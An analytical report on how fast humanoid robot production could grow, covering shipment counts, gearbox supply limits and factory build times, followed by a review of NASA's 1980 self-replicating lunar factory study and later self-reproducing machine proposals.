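Counts of humanoid robots for 2025 range from 7,000 to 20,000, partly because organisations include different machines. The IFR's count of 7,000 excludes consumer robots, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. It must also exclude some other robots or some makers, because the two largest makers alone shipped over 9,000, according to the Omdia data in TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026).

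*Chinese vendors dominate humanoid robot market in 2025* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the research firm IDC counted nearly 18,000 robots, including semi-humanoid and wheeled models. The IFR doesn't require legs either, so wheeled robots can't explain the gap between its count and IDC's. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2026) counts installations and attributes nearly 5% of them, or almost 800, to Tesla. IDC says Tesla was still testing its robot internally that year, so Counterpoint apparently includes robots that makers use themselves. The highest count, about 20,000, comes from a Chinese industry alliance and covers only Chinese makers.

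*Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives three different counts of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026, and *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (TechNode, 2026) gives a fourth, from IDC.

| Organisation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IFR | About 7,000 | No figure |
| Omdia | About 13,000 | No figure |
| Counterpoint | About 16,000 | Over 22,000 |
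| IDC | Nearly 18,000 | Nearly 25,000 |
| Smart Analytics Global | No figure | 19,100 |
| Chinese industry alliance, Chinese makers only | About 20,000 | Over 30,000 |

The highest count for 2026 is more than 50% above the lowest, but the growth rates are closer together. According to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026), Smart Analytics Global's count rose from 5,100 to 19,100 in a year, doubling every 6.3 months. Counterpoint's nearly quadrupled, doubling about every 6 months, and IDC's grew more than fivefold, doubling every 5 months. The pace that Denain and Rivière measured up to 2025 has therefore continued so far.

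Market researchers expect growth to slow. Smart Analytics Global forecasts about 60,000 humanoids in 2026 and half a million in 2030, a doubling every 16 months. Bank of America expects 90,000 and 1.2 million, a doubling every 13 months, but its figure for 2026 already looks too high. Counterpoint counted about 38,000 in the first nine months, so makers would have to ship 52,000 in the last three, over three times as many as in the previous quarter. In April, IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecast over 510,000 humanoids for 2030. By September, IDC had raised this by nearly half, to more than 750,000, so its forecast is still uncertain.

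### What past surges in demand suggest

These forecasters predict how many humanoids people will buy. Denain and Rivière instead ask how many humanoids companies could make if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and buyers wanted almost any number of them. They look partly at industries in which a shock, usually a war, pushed up demand. In the table, a growth factor of 2 means that output doubled in a year. The last column divides the factor after the shock by the factor before it.

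| Product | Yearly growth factor before | Yearly growth factor after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted (FPV) drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
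| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

From the most comparable cases, Denain and Rivière take an acceleration of 1.4 to 2.2 and apply it to robots. Quadruped output doubles every 10 months, so it grows 2.3-fold in a year. After a surge it would grow by:

$$2.3 \times 1.4 \approx 3.2 \quad \text{to} \quad 2.3 \times 2.2 \approx 5.1 \text{ times a year}$$

That is a doubling every five to seven months, close to the reported five to eight. The reported range for mature types of robot is 10 to 16 months. Production of robot arms is growing so slowly now that, at the lower acceleration, it would still take about 20 months to double, which is five times as fast as the current rate.

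The range depends a lot on which cases count as comparable. It excludes the largest acceleration, rubber, and the smallest, drones. It also rests on the assumption that a surge multiplies whatever growth an industry already has, but an industry already doubling every few months may have less room to accelerate than one that is not growing.

It is unclear whether the wartime cases overstate how fast robot production could grow. Governments ordered car factories to make tanks and aircraft, and they are unlikely to give similar orders for robots. But robots that could replace much of the world's manual labour would be worth far more than any product in the table, and investors would not expect demand to vanish at the end of a war. Even with wartime funding, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing. Ukraine's drone makers grew from small workshops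 to producing over two million drones a year, but making a drone takes much less specialised equipment than making a humanoid.

### How long a factory takes

The other approach is to list what a robot maker needs and find what would run out first. The time it takes to build new factories limits how soon output can rise much above its trend. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial car production in 8 months. Denain and Rivière think 6 to 9 months is realistic for a robot factory in China if money is not a constraint, although 10 to 12 is more usual. In most Western countries, a new plant takes two years or more. Fully refitting the assembly lines of an old car plant is faster there, taking 6 to 10 months.

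Denain and Rivière estimate floor space from RoboFab, Agility's humanoid factory in Oregon. It covers about 6,500 square metres and currently makes 150 to 500 robots a year, with a target of 10,000. They assume it will reach 60% of the target, which gives about one robot per square metre per year, similar to a car plant's output. At that rate, making ten million humanoids a year would need roughly 10 million square metres, or 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas.

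A newer plant, which UBTech opened in Liuzhou in September 2026, covers 14,000 square metres and is designed to make 10,000 humanoids a year. At that density, making ten million robots a year would take 14 million square metres. NDTV's *One Robot Every 10 Minutes* (2026) reports that UBTech says it raised its capacity from 1,000 to 10,000 a year in under nine months, which fits the estimate for China. At one robot every 10 minutes, the plant needs only 1,667 hours to make 10,000, or about 208 eight-hour shifts. With three shifts a day it could make perhaps three times as many, provided it had the parts. However, UBTech expects to ship only 5,000 of its main industrial model in 2026, and its factory space is growing faster than its orders.

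The staffing estimate is less certain. Denain and Rivière expect 20 giant plants to need about 40,000 construction workers and then 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them, based on battery and car factories. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people. With the same number of workers per square metre, factories making ten million robots a year would need nearly 800,000. Large plants should need fewer people per robot, but nobody has run one yet. The estimate covers only the robot factories, and many more people would work for their suppliers.

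### Why gearboxes run out first

Most parts would not hold humanoid production back. The world makes about 7 billion cameras and tens of billions of bearings a year, so even a million humanoids would use a tiny share of either. Servo motors would run out at about 4.5 million humanoids a year, and torque sensors and precise position sensors at about 1.25 million each, but speed reducers would run out first.

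A reducer is a set of gears between a motor and a joint. Small electric motors spin fast but turn with little force, or torque, and a robot's joints need the reverse. With a reduction ratio $N$:

$$\text{joint speed} = \frac{\text{motor speed}}{N} \qquad \text{joint torque} = \text{motor torque} \times N \times \text{efficiency}$$

A hypothetical motor turns 3,000 times a minute with a torque of 0.5 newton-metres. Attached directly to a robot's shoulder, it could hold up only 85 grams at 60 centimetres. With a 100-to-1 reducer that is 80% efficient, the shoulder turns 30 times a minute with a torque of 40 newton-metres, enough to hold 5 kilograms at the same distance, ignoring the weight of the arm. humanoid.guide's *The Humanoid Actuation Report* (2026) gives ratios of 50:1 to 160:1 for arms. Many legs have ratios of only 5:1 to 10:1, so that the joint can yield when the foot hits the ground.

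Humanoids use three main kinds of reducer. A planetary reducer has small gears that circle a central one, and robots use it in joints that carry a lot of weight, such as the thighs. A cycloidal reducer, common in elbows, has a disc that wobbles inside a ring of pins. In a strain wave gear, the motor turns an oval plug inside a thin, flexible cup and presses the cup's teeth into a rigid ring with two more teeth than the cup. Each turn of the motor moves the cup by two teeth, so a cup with 200 teeth gives a ratio of 100 in a very small space.

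According to *Building Humanoid Robots* (2023), a paper from Kollmorgen, which makes robot motors, planetary gears are cheap and efficient but have some backlash, or play between the teeth, while strain wave gears have none. A tenth of a degree of play at the shoulder lets a hand 70 centimetres away shift by about 1.2 millimetres. That hardly matters when loading a welding fixture with a 5-millimetre tolerance, but it is far too much when inserting a close-fitting peg, unless the robot can guide it in by touch.

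The basic humanoid in Denain and Rivière's parts list has 6 planetary and 4 cycloidal reducers. Their figures also imply 12 strain wave gears. World output is about 3 million, 2 million and 12 million a year, and since each robot needs all three kinds, the scarcest sets the limit:

$$\min\left(\frac{3\text{ million}}{6},\ \frac{2\text{ million}}{4},\ \frac{12\text{ million}}{12}\right) = 500{,}000 \text{ humanoids a year}$$

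This is about 30 times the output of 2025, but only if no other product uses any of the reducers. If other machines used three quarters of the planetary reducers, the limit would be 125,000. Quadrupeds need 4 planetary reducers each and could alone take a large share. On current trends, Denain and Rivière expect factories to be making about 500,000 quadrupeds and 200,000 humanoids a year by the end of 2027. Together these would need 3.2 million planetary reducers, more than the world makes now, so gear makers have to expand even without a surge in demand.

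More dexterous hands could lower the limit sharply. According to Denain and Rivière, Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators per hand. If each of the 100 actuators in its two hands had its own strain wave gear, a robot would need 112 gears instead of 12, and current gear output would be enough for only about 107,000 robots. Finger gears are also much smaller than those for other joints, and existing factories may not be able to make many of them.

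Denain and Rivière doubt that this will slow the first wave much, because warehouse work and light manufacturing don't need such hands, and Physical Intelligence's models have done precise work with simple grippers. Their reasoning is fair for robots that carry boxes, but less reassuring for robots that would assemble gearboxes and connectors, where touch and fine control probably matter more.

Designers can also work around a shortage. Some drive the knees and ankles with a motor and screw, as humanoid.guide describes, so these joints do not need a planetary reducer. A robot with screws in place of all 6 planetary reducers, and strain wave gears in its elbows, would need 16 strain wave gears. Present output of these gears would then be enough for 750,000 humanoids a year, if there were enough screws.

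Gear makers can expand fairly easily for a precision industry. They work to tolerances of micrometres, while chip factories work to nanometres, and they don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, in line with existing plans. Schaeffler, for example, will start mass production of strain wave gears for humanoids in Germany in 2027, according to humanoid.guide's *Schaeffler targets 2027 for humanoid gearbox production*. The company has made more than 2 million such gears over the past ten years, or about 200,000 a year. At 12 per robot, that would equip fewer than 17,000 humanoids a year.

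### A surge at the end of 2027

Denain and Rivière combine these limits in a scenario. Robots become able to do most manual work, and demand takes off at the end of 2027, when humanoid output is about 200,000 a year. Companies spend much of 2028 building factories, which leaves about two years of production at full speed. These are the yearly rates they expect by the end of 2030:

| Type of robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Very difficult |
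|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million, possibly 20 million | No figure |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The estimate based on past surges is higher for humanoids, at 10 to 30 million, because it leaves out the year of construction and the shortage of reducers.

The plausible range depends on gear makers producing 10 to 20 times as many reducers as they do today. If they had already doubled output when the surge began, reaching ten times today's level would require output to grow about 1.7-fold each year for three years, the rate at which shell production grew after the invasion of Ukraine. Making 15 million humanoids would take 30 times today's output, so output would have to grow nearly 2.5-fold each year, almost as fast as American fighter plane production grew in the Second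 World War. The lower end therefore seems reasonable if demand is unlimited, but the upper end would take something like a war economy.

Even making ten million humanoids a year would not replace much of the workforce by 2030. If output grew at a constant rate from 200,000 to 10 million a year over the three years, makers would build about 7.5 million humanoids. If each worked day and night, doing the work of three people, they would replace about 22 million of the billions of people who do physical work.

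The scenario also assumes there will be enough demand. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reports that many industrial customers want machines that work 99.99% of the time, which allows about three minutes of downtime a month, and that Agility has reached this level only in specific applications. Customers who wait for proof of reliability would spread their orders over several years. Every robot also has to be installed, and Denain and Rivière's inventory does not include the integrators who do this work.

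The most important assumption is that robots do not speed up robot production. Denain and Rivière expect them to do so eventually, but only after the first few waves of capable machines. The assumption is probably right for the first year or two. About 200,000 humanoids might exist at the end of 2027, enough in theory to fill every job in the 20 giant plants, but companies could hire people for those jobs. The delay comes mainly from installing and testing production lines and from expanding the supply of gears. Robots would shorten it only if they could do that work faster than the people who do it now, or if there were too few people to hire for it.

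## What did the self-reproducing machine proposals of the 1980s and 1990s specify?

In 1980 a small group at NASA designed a factory that would run without people and build more factories like itself. The idea goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who in the late 1940s described a machine that assembles a copy of itself from a store of loose parts.

Von Neumann's machine has an arm and a tape of instructions. It follows the tape to pick up parts one at a time, check each one, throw back the wrong ones and join the right ones together until it has built a second machine. The second machine's tape is blank, so it can't do anything until the first machine copies its own tape onto it and switches the new machine on.

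Von Neumann's machine follows the instructions on its tape to build, then copies the tape without interpreting it. Because of this copying step, the tape doesn't have to describe itself. This resolves an old objection that a machine containing a full description of itself would also need a description of that description, and so on forever.

This shows that self-reproduction is logically possible, but not how hard it is, because the difficulty depends on what people supply, and the machine is given its parts. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) points out that reproduction would be very easy for a robot that only had to put a fuse into another robot that was otherwise finished.

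### How NASA came to study the idea

According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), few people knew of von Neumann's machine before *Scientific American* described it in 1955. Much later, the cost of sending equipment into space led NASA to take an interest. At a workshop in Woods Hole, Massachusetts, in June 1979, one working group considered how to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon. It assumed that delivering 100 tons of machinery would cost about a billion dollars. According to the *Preface* to NASA's later study, the group found that a fixed plant would need 6,000 years, while one that first built copies of itself would need less than 20.

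The fixed plant would make about 167 tons of cells a year. After 12 doublings there would be 4,096 such plants, together making more than 680,000 tons a year. A self-reproducing plant could therefore finish within 20 years if it doubled at least every 18 months or so, but nobody had yet designed one.

NASA's head, Robert Frosch, spent most of the workshop with this group. That September he told an audience in San Francisco that the necessary technology was "presently available" and that engineers could develop a replicating machine in "a decade or so". He thought 100 tons of machinery on the Moon could grow within 20 years into an industry making 20 billion pounds (about 9 million metric tons) of aluminium a year. Omni magazine reported that the speech embarrassed some NASA officials, who said privately that the agency had no detailed plan for such robots.

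NASA held a ten-week study of automation in space at the University of Santa Clara in the summer of 1980. According to Freitas and Merkle, its leaders had informally decided to avoid fully self-replicating machines, but Frosch visited in the third week and insisted that somebody look at them. Four participants then left another team to do so. The official account lists their team as if it had existed from the start. Freitas was one of the four, so he knew what happened but was hardly neutral. If his account is right, the team had about seven weeks, which helps explain why many of its numbers are rough.

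### A factory that builds whole copies

*First Attempt To Define A Self-Replicating System* (Bradley, 1980) records that one of NASA's advisers had asked why engineers could not program a computer-controlled lathe to reproduce itself, since "a lathe can produce a lathe, properly operated". A lathe shapes metal parts, but something else has to make the metal, wind the motor and assemble the parts. The team therefore designed a self-reproducing machine system, a set of machines that can together make another set, though no single machine has to copy itself.

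The team took most of its first design from *Self-replicating systems* (von Tiesenhausen and Darbro, 1980), work from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. A materials plant digs up soil and turns it into bars, sheets and ingots. A parts plant makes these into components, which go either to a production facility that assembles useful goods or to a "universal constructor" that assembles another factory. The constructor has a fixed station and several mobile machines, which carry parts to the new site, build the factory and test it. The constructor then copies its instructions into the new factory and hands over control. Stores between the stages let the rest of the factory keep working when one stage breaks down.

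NASA's *Feasibility*, the study chapter that sets out both designs, gives two plans for a field of these factories. In the first, each factory builds three copies at the same time and then switches to making goods, which gives 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 factories after three generations. In the second, each factory builds its three copies one after another, which gives 326 factories after nine building cycles.

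If building three copies at once takes as long as building them one after another, both plans take the same time, but the sequential plan produces eight times as many factories. Its first copy starts building copies of its own while its parent is still working on the next one.

The weak point of this design is its size. The team thought it might need gigawatts of electricity, and Freitas and Merkle give tens of gigawatts for an entire field. At the assumed 15% efficiency, generating ten gigawatts would take about 50 square kilometres of solar panels in full overhead sunlight. Each factory would have to make the panels for its own copies.

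### A seed that grows

Freitas developed the second design, which expands outwards from a 100-ton "seed", a disc 120 metres across under a roof of solar cells. Before the seed can work, robots have to spend a year choosing and levelling a site, setting up navigation beacons and building the factory from the equipment in the landing craft.

Five paving robots melt the soil with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs. Mining robots, which are modified front loaders, dig a ring-shaped pit around the factory and tip the soil into hoppers at the factory's edge. They also carry waste back to fill the inner side of the pit, and the factory can later expand over the filled ground.

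In the chemical section, machines separate the soil into minerals with an electric field, then use hydrofluoric acid and other processes to extract metals, oxygen and other materials. The fabrication section melts and casts these materials into parts, cuts the parts that must fit closely with lasers, draws wire and makes electronics. Robots in the assembly section fetch the parts from a warehouse, put them together and inspect the result. Mobile robots then take the new machines to the edge of the factory and install them there, or use them for repairs.

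NASA gives these estimates for a seed that can make 100 tons of its own components in a working year:

| Part of the seed | Mass in tons | Power in kilowatts |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation beacons | 1 | Not given |
| Paving robots | 12 | Up to 10 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 | Up to 10 |
| Chemical processing | 15.3–76.4 | 380–11,000 |
| Parts fabrication | 0.1–20 | 0.3–345 |
| Assembly, warehouse and repair | 6.1–7.2 | 56–76 |
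| Computer | 2.2 | 37 |
| Solar roof | 22 | Supplies the rest |
| Total | About 63–145 | About 470–11,500 |

Assembly, the work most like that of today's general-purpose robots, accounts for only 5% to 10% of the mass. The team was much less sure about the machinery that makes materials and parts. The highest estimate for fabrication is almost 150 times the lowest, but the lowest seems to leave out the electronics plant, which is listed at about 3 tons in the same source.

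The seed's total mass determines how quickly it can copy itself. If it makes 100 tons a year, a 63-ton seed can replace its own mass in under 8 months, while a 145-ton seed needs more than 17. The team assumed a mass of 100 tons and a replication time of one year, partly because four Apollo missions could have carried about that much and Frosch had already used the figure in speeches. The estimates showed only that 100 tons was possible.

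The energy figures are plausible but just as uncertain. The expected 1.7 megawatts would supply about 150 kilowatt-hours for each kilogram of new machinery, roughly ten times the energy needed to smelt a kilogram of aluminium. Covering the disc with 15% efficient solar cells could supply about 2.3 megawatts with the sun overhead. At the top of the team's range, the seed would need five times as much and would have to build a much larger roof of solar cells before it could work at full speed.

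Describing the whole seed would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, less than many phones now store. The team was right that computer memory would not be the obstacle. It also did not insist on full autonomy, since the factory could still grow if people controlled the lunar machines from Earth or lived in the factory and helped it reproduce. The industrial economy already reproduces itself and grows with people as part of the system.

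### A roadmap in four phases

The team proposed to develop the technology on Earth first. People would supply less finished materials in each successive phase, apart from the second, which adds a wider range of products:

| Phase | What people supply | What the machines must do |
|---|---|---|
| A | Finished parts and subassemblies | Assemble a working robot that can build another |
| B | More kinds of finished parts | Assemble useful products as well |
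| C | Metal ingots, bars and sheets | Make every part, including those of the parts-making machines |
| D | Ores, minerals and soil | Extract every material, and make the machines that do so |

This roadmap is better than most later ones because each phase has a test that is hard to argue about, which is whether the robot builds a working copy from the supplied parts. With a milestone such as "limited dexterous manipulation", someone has to judge whether a hand has achieved it.

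Phase A also requires what the team called the fertility test. After Robot 1 builds Robot 2, Robot 2 must build Robot 3 in the same way. This shows that Robot 2 can also reproduce. A copy could look like the original but lack part of the program, or have an arm too badly aligned to assemble anything.

NASA's *Realization*, the study's plan for carrying out the work, describes the demonstration. Robot 1 builds Robot 2 from subassemblies in a depot, starting with a base that also holds the electronics. It builds the computer and motor controls, then the arms. It plugs in the power cord, copies its software onto a diskette, puts the diskette into Robot 2's computer and presses the start button. The team could have copied the program over a cable, but wanted spectators to see separate machines rather than one machine getting bigger. To make the show cheap to repeat, the robots would take each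 other apart by running their instructions in reverse. The designers would therefore have to use bolts instead of glue or welds.

The team had in mind a PUMA, a then-common industrial arm with about 500 distinguishable parts. The demonstration would start with about two dozen subassemblies, which the depot would keep in known positions, so the task is closer than it looks to that of the robot that only inserts a fuse. Freitas and Merkle list 20 steps, from bolting down the base to starting the new computer. At 99% success per step, two generations, or 40 steps in all, would succeed about 67% of the time. If the robot had to assemble 500 separate parts instead, even 99.9% success per part would give only a 61% chance of finishing one copy.

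The team estimated that the demonstration would take about five years and cost $5 million to $50 million in 1980 dollars. Charles Spalding of Unimation, which made the PUMA, agreed that five years was probably enough with adequate money and staff. Much of the time would go into redesigning the arm so that a similar arm could assemble it.

Passing the fertility test would be limited evidence about how a large population of factories would perform. In the field of 326, some factories are nine generations removed from the original. If each copy were slightly less accurate than its parent, the first three robots could work and a later one fail. Inspection and calibration against a fixed standard would help, but the factory would also have to make and maintain the measuring equipment.

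The difficulty rises steeply at phase C. In phase A, people can buy a gearbox and put it in the depot, but in phase C the robots must make the gears and the machine that cuts them, including that machine's own gears. This raises the question of closure, the degree to which a machine system can provide everything it needs to reproduce itself. The team expected phase D to be harder still, because the machines would also have to produce their own alloys and process chemicals.

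By this measure, current robots are at an early stage. Almond's Axol can finish spacers for other Axols, but passing the fertility test requires producing a complete robot.

The overall timeline is 20 years, including about 16 years for demonstrating universal construction and about eight years each for making parts and processing materials. NASA's *Conclusions and Recommendations* called for a factory to begin operating on the Moon early in the 21st century.

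### The growth table

The team calculated how quickly the seed would grow if it made 100 tons of machinery a year. Let $N$ be the number of seeds, or the equivalent mass of machinery, and $T$ the number of working years since landing. If each seed builds one copy a year by itself:

$$T = 1 + \log_2 N \qquad \text{or} \qquad N = 2^{T-1}$$

The extra year is for setting up the original seed. After ten working years, the number of seeds has doubled nine times to 512, with a total output of 51,200 tons a year.

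The study also gives a faster case in which all the seeds work together on the next one. Two seeds can build a third in half a year, three can build a fourth in a third of a year, and so on. The printed formula is:

$$T = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{N}$$

These are some of the results in NASA's table:

| Working years | Calendar years | Seeds, ordinary doubling | Tons a year | Seeds, faster case | Tons a year |
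|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 5 | 10 | 16 | 1,600 | 83 | 8,300 |
| 10 | 20 | 512 | 51,200 | 12,367 | 1,236,700 |
| 15 | 30 | 16,384 | 1,638,400 | 1,835,426 | 183,542,600 |
| 18 | 36 | 131,072 | 13,107,200 | 36,865,517 | 3,686,551,700 |

The team's best-known claim, that output could reach about a million tons a year "in just 10 years", is true only in the faster case and counts only working years. The table treats ten working years as 20 calendar years, presumably because the factory runs on sunlight and its site on the Moon is dark half the time. With ordinary doubling, output would pass a million tons a year after a little over 14 working years, or almost 29 calendar years.

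The text also gives a wrong formula for the output from $N$ seeds, $P = 100 \log_2 N$ tons a year, although the table correctly uses $P = 100N$. For 512 seeds the wrong formula gives 900 tons instead of 51,200, and for a single seed it gives zero. Freitas and Zachary (1981) repeated both the wrong formula and the million-ton claim in a conference paper.

The faster column seems to contain another mistake. It lists one seed at the end of the first working year and four seeds one year later, but the second figure should be two, because a seed that makes 100 tons a year can build only one copy in its first year of production. The formula leaves out the set-up year that the ordinary case includes. If that year is included, the faster case gives about 4,550 seeds and 455,000 tons a year after ten working years, and reaches a million tons in the eleventh.

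The assumption of perfect cooperation is a bigger problem than the missing year. It implies that 12,367 seeds would together finish a new 100-ton factory every 43 minutes, each contributing 8 kilograms. The growing seed is meant to achieve similar growth more realistically, by putting each new machine to work as soon as it is ready, before the rest of its factory exists. But an extra mining robot is no use until the chemical section can handle more soil, so the sections would have to expand together. Actual growth would probably fall between the two cases, which differ by a factor of 24 after ten working years and 281 after 18.

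Geometry also slows growth. If one factory expands as a disc, its area grows in proportion to the number of seeds, but its edge grows only with the square root of that number. At 12,367 seeds the disc would be about 13 kilometres across, and each metre of edge would have to supply 111 times as much soil as with one seed. Freitas and Merkle describe a similar limit for separate factories on a flat surface. Once neighbours surround a factory, it has no room for another copy, so only factories at the boundary can reproduce. The number of factories then grows with the square of time instead of doubling at a steady rate. The team proposed leaving transport routes through the factory or sending new seeds to distant sites. Either could work, but both would take machinery and time that the growth table does not include.

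Another group, at the Space Studies Institute in Princeton, proposed a faster plan in the same year by giving up the goal of making everything. Its machines would make 90% of the mass of a space factory and receive the rest from Earth, according to the *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review*. Engineers call such imports vitamin parts, because the system needs small amounts of them but can't make them. The group expected a copy every 90 days and seven doublings in about two years. The institute's founder, the physicist Gerard O'Neill, later gave the year 2000 as a realistic date for partly self-replicating pilot plants, with doubling times as short as two months, but no such plant existed by then.

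### Desert machines made of common elements

In 1995 the physicists Klaus Lackner of Los Alamos National Laboratory and Christopher Wendt of the University of Wisconsin published a proposal for self-reproducing machines on Earth. Colonies of small robots, which they called auxons, would cover deserts with solar panels and eventually supply electricity, remove carbon dioxide from the air or desalinate water. Bass's 1995 article *Robot, Build Thyself* traces the project to an evening in 1992 when the two wondered why scientists no longer planned anything on the scale of the pyramids.

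Some robots would scrape up the top few centimetres of soil, and others would carry it to electric furnaces. Other machines would shape the furnaces' products into parts and solar panels, which assembly robots would install. According to Freitas and Merkle, the robots would be 10 to 30 centimetres in size, with one for about every 10 square metres. The robots would run only on a grid of ceramic tracks spaced one metre apart, and the tracks would also carry their electricity.

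The tracks would spare the robots from crossing rough ground or recognising where they were, and would let each do one simple task. Lackner wanted machines cheap enough that losing one would not matter. They would respond to what was happening nearby, whereas NASA's lunar machines would be controlled by a central computer. People could stop the colony by sending a radio signal to shut down the panels.

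This approach is closer to a conventional factory than to a general-purpose robot, because it keeps the surroundings predictable so that the machines can stay simple. A self-reproducing system can do this because it makes the same things repeatedly. However, it must also make and maintain the tracks, and each special-purpose robot adds to what the colony has to build.

Lackner and Wendt restricted the chemistry to the ten most common elements in ordinary soil. If the robots relied on a rare element, they would have to dig up and heat far more soil than they used, which would slow growth. Silicon removes the oxygen from the oxides of iron, magnesium and other metals, and turns into quartz. Carbon then removes the oxygen from the quartz and recovers the silicon. Further reactions recover the carbon and hydrogen, so after the initial supply the process needs only soil, air and power.

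Lackner and Wendt's process uses common ingredients but needs temperatures of up to about 2,300°C. They acknowledged that hydrogen could easily leak at such temperatures, and on Earth it could explode. Other designers preferred acid processes, which run cooler and waste less energy. But NASA's version needs fluorine, which makes up less than 0.02% of the lunar soil, so the factory would have to recycle nearly all of its acid.

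Lackner and Wendt expected the colony to double every three to six months. A colony the size of a football field that doubled every six months would cover about 5,600 square kilometres after ten years and 20 doublings, an area slightly smaller than Delaware. Bass wrote that it could cover the continent in that time, but covering North America in ten years would require doubling about every 3.7 months. If the colony doubled every three months, it would run out of land well before the ten years were up, since the calculation gives a final area more than ten times the surface of the Earth.

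The energy claim is more plausible. Lackner and Wendt calculated that a million square kilometres would produce 25 times the world's electricity output at the time. That is roughly 37 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, which is reasonable for solar panels in a desert.

The proposal included no blueprints for the robots, and its cost estimate ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion. Freitas and Merkle note that it listed the elements in the soil but not those in the robots, furnaces or chip-making equipment, so it did not show that the colony could make all its own parts. The proposal also overstated what existing automation could do. Lackner said robots could already build a car almost entirely by themselves, but people still load many of the parts that those robots weld.

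### Assemblers before parts-makers

In *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems*, written in the late 1990s, J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist at the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing in California, considered which machines should be built first. He was interested in machines built atom by atom, which nobody knew how to make. His estimates of their speed have little bearing on factories, but much of his argument about the order of construction applies to machines of any size.

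Let $s$ be the number of assembly operations needed to build a machine, $n$ the number of working units inside it and $a$ the number of operations each unit performs in an hour. The time the machine takes to copy itself is then:

$$g = \frac{s}{n\,a}$$

In an invented example, a robot with one arm takes 1,000 operations to build and performs 10 an hour, so it copies itself in 100 hours. A second arm doubles its speed, but if it also doubles the operations needed to 2,000, copying still takes 100 hours. If engineers instead add a simple special-purpose tool that takes 200 operations to build and works as fast as the arm, the robot copies itself in 1,200 ÷ 20 = 60 hours. Hall concluded that a self-replicating system benefits from adding specialised machines to each unit, but not from adding more machines of the same kind.

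Hall also worked out when such a system should stop growing and start making its product. If the product is $S$ times as large as the first machine, and the machines double $k$ times before they switch, the total time in generations is:

$$k + \frac{S}{2^k}$$

More doublings delay the start of production but make it faster. The total time is shortest when the combined size of the machines is about 69% of the size of the product. For a million tons of solar cells and a 100-ton plant that doubles every year, that is about 6,900 plants. The best whole number of doublings is 13, which gives 8,192 plants. They would then make the cells in about 15 months, finishing a little over 14 years after the first plant starts work.

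Hall assigned making parts and assembling them to separate machines. A machine that makes parts, such as a 3D printer, can usually make only things smaller than itself, and works best with rigid pieces. An assembly robot has to reach across something as large as itself and join pieces that move. A machine that did both jobs would probably be worse at each, because making parts requires precision and stiffness and assembly requires range.

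Hall recommended building the assembler first. If people supply the parts, an assembly robot can immediately build more assembly robots, but a parts-maker can only produce parts. The robots can then build parts-making machines, which replace one of the outside supplies, and later the machines that prepare the materials, with the system still able to reproduce at every stage. This is almost the same order as NASA's phases, but Hall based it on an analysis of growth rather than on what was easiest to demonstrate.

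Hall's order is good for getting started but less informative about how fast output can grow. If assembly robots multiply while people still make the gears, the supply of gears limits output, as it does for humanoids in Denain and Rivière's estimates. The robots would speed up growth only when they could also expand the supply of parts.

### What became of the NASA plan

NASA did not fund the programme. Frosch left when the administration changed in 1981, and the new leadership chose not to pursue it, probably encouraged by sceptics inside the agency, according to Freitas and Merkle. Von Tiesenhausen submitted an official proposal for further research, but it seems to have produced no results. Charles Rosen, who had founded the robotics division at the Stanford Research Institute, tried and failed to interest the National Science Foundation.

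George Friedman later recalled practical objections from the heads of robotics at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the University of Southern California, who said that self-replication was too difficult, would take too long to develop and was unnecessary for scientific missions. The last point was probably right. A space probe needs one reliable machine, and self-reproduction is worthwhile only for something like making a million tons of solar cells, which NASA had no approved plan to do. Frosch himself said that too many other problems had got in the way. He wrote to Freitas in 1983 that he knew of nobody working seriously on the subject.

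The *Space Solar Power Review Vol 13 Num 1&2*, a retrospective from 1994, also found that NASA had done little relevant research. A decade later, researchers on a NASA-funded study called it incredible that nobody had yet built a useful self-replicating system (quoted in Foresight Institute's *Study finds self-replicating nanomachines feasible*).

Japan put more money into industrial automation. Its government began a seven-year programme in flexible manufacturing worth about 57 million dollars, after a study listed "self-reproduction" among the goals for unmanned factories. In 1980 Fanuc announced a plant where robots would make other robots and electronic equipment, with 100 supervisory staff and about 70 million dollars of output in the first year. Freitas and Zachary took this as a sign of progress towards their own proposed factory. The plant was good evidence that automation could reduce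 the labour needed to make robots, but it still bought materials and relied on people, so it did not have to solve the problems of phases C and D.

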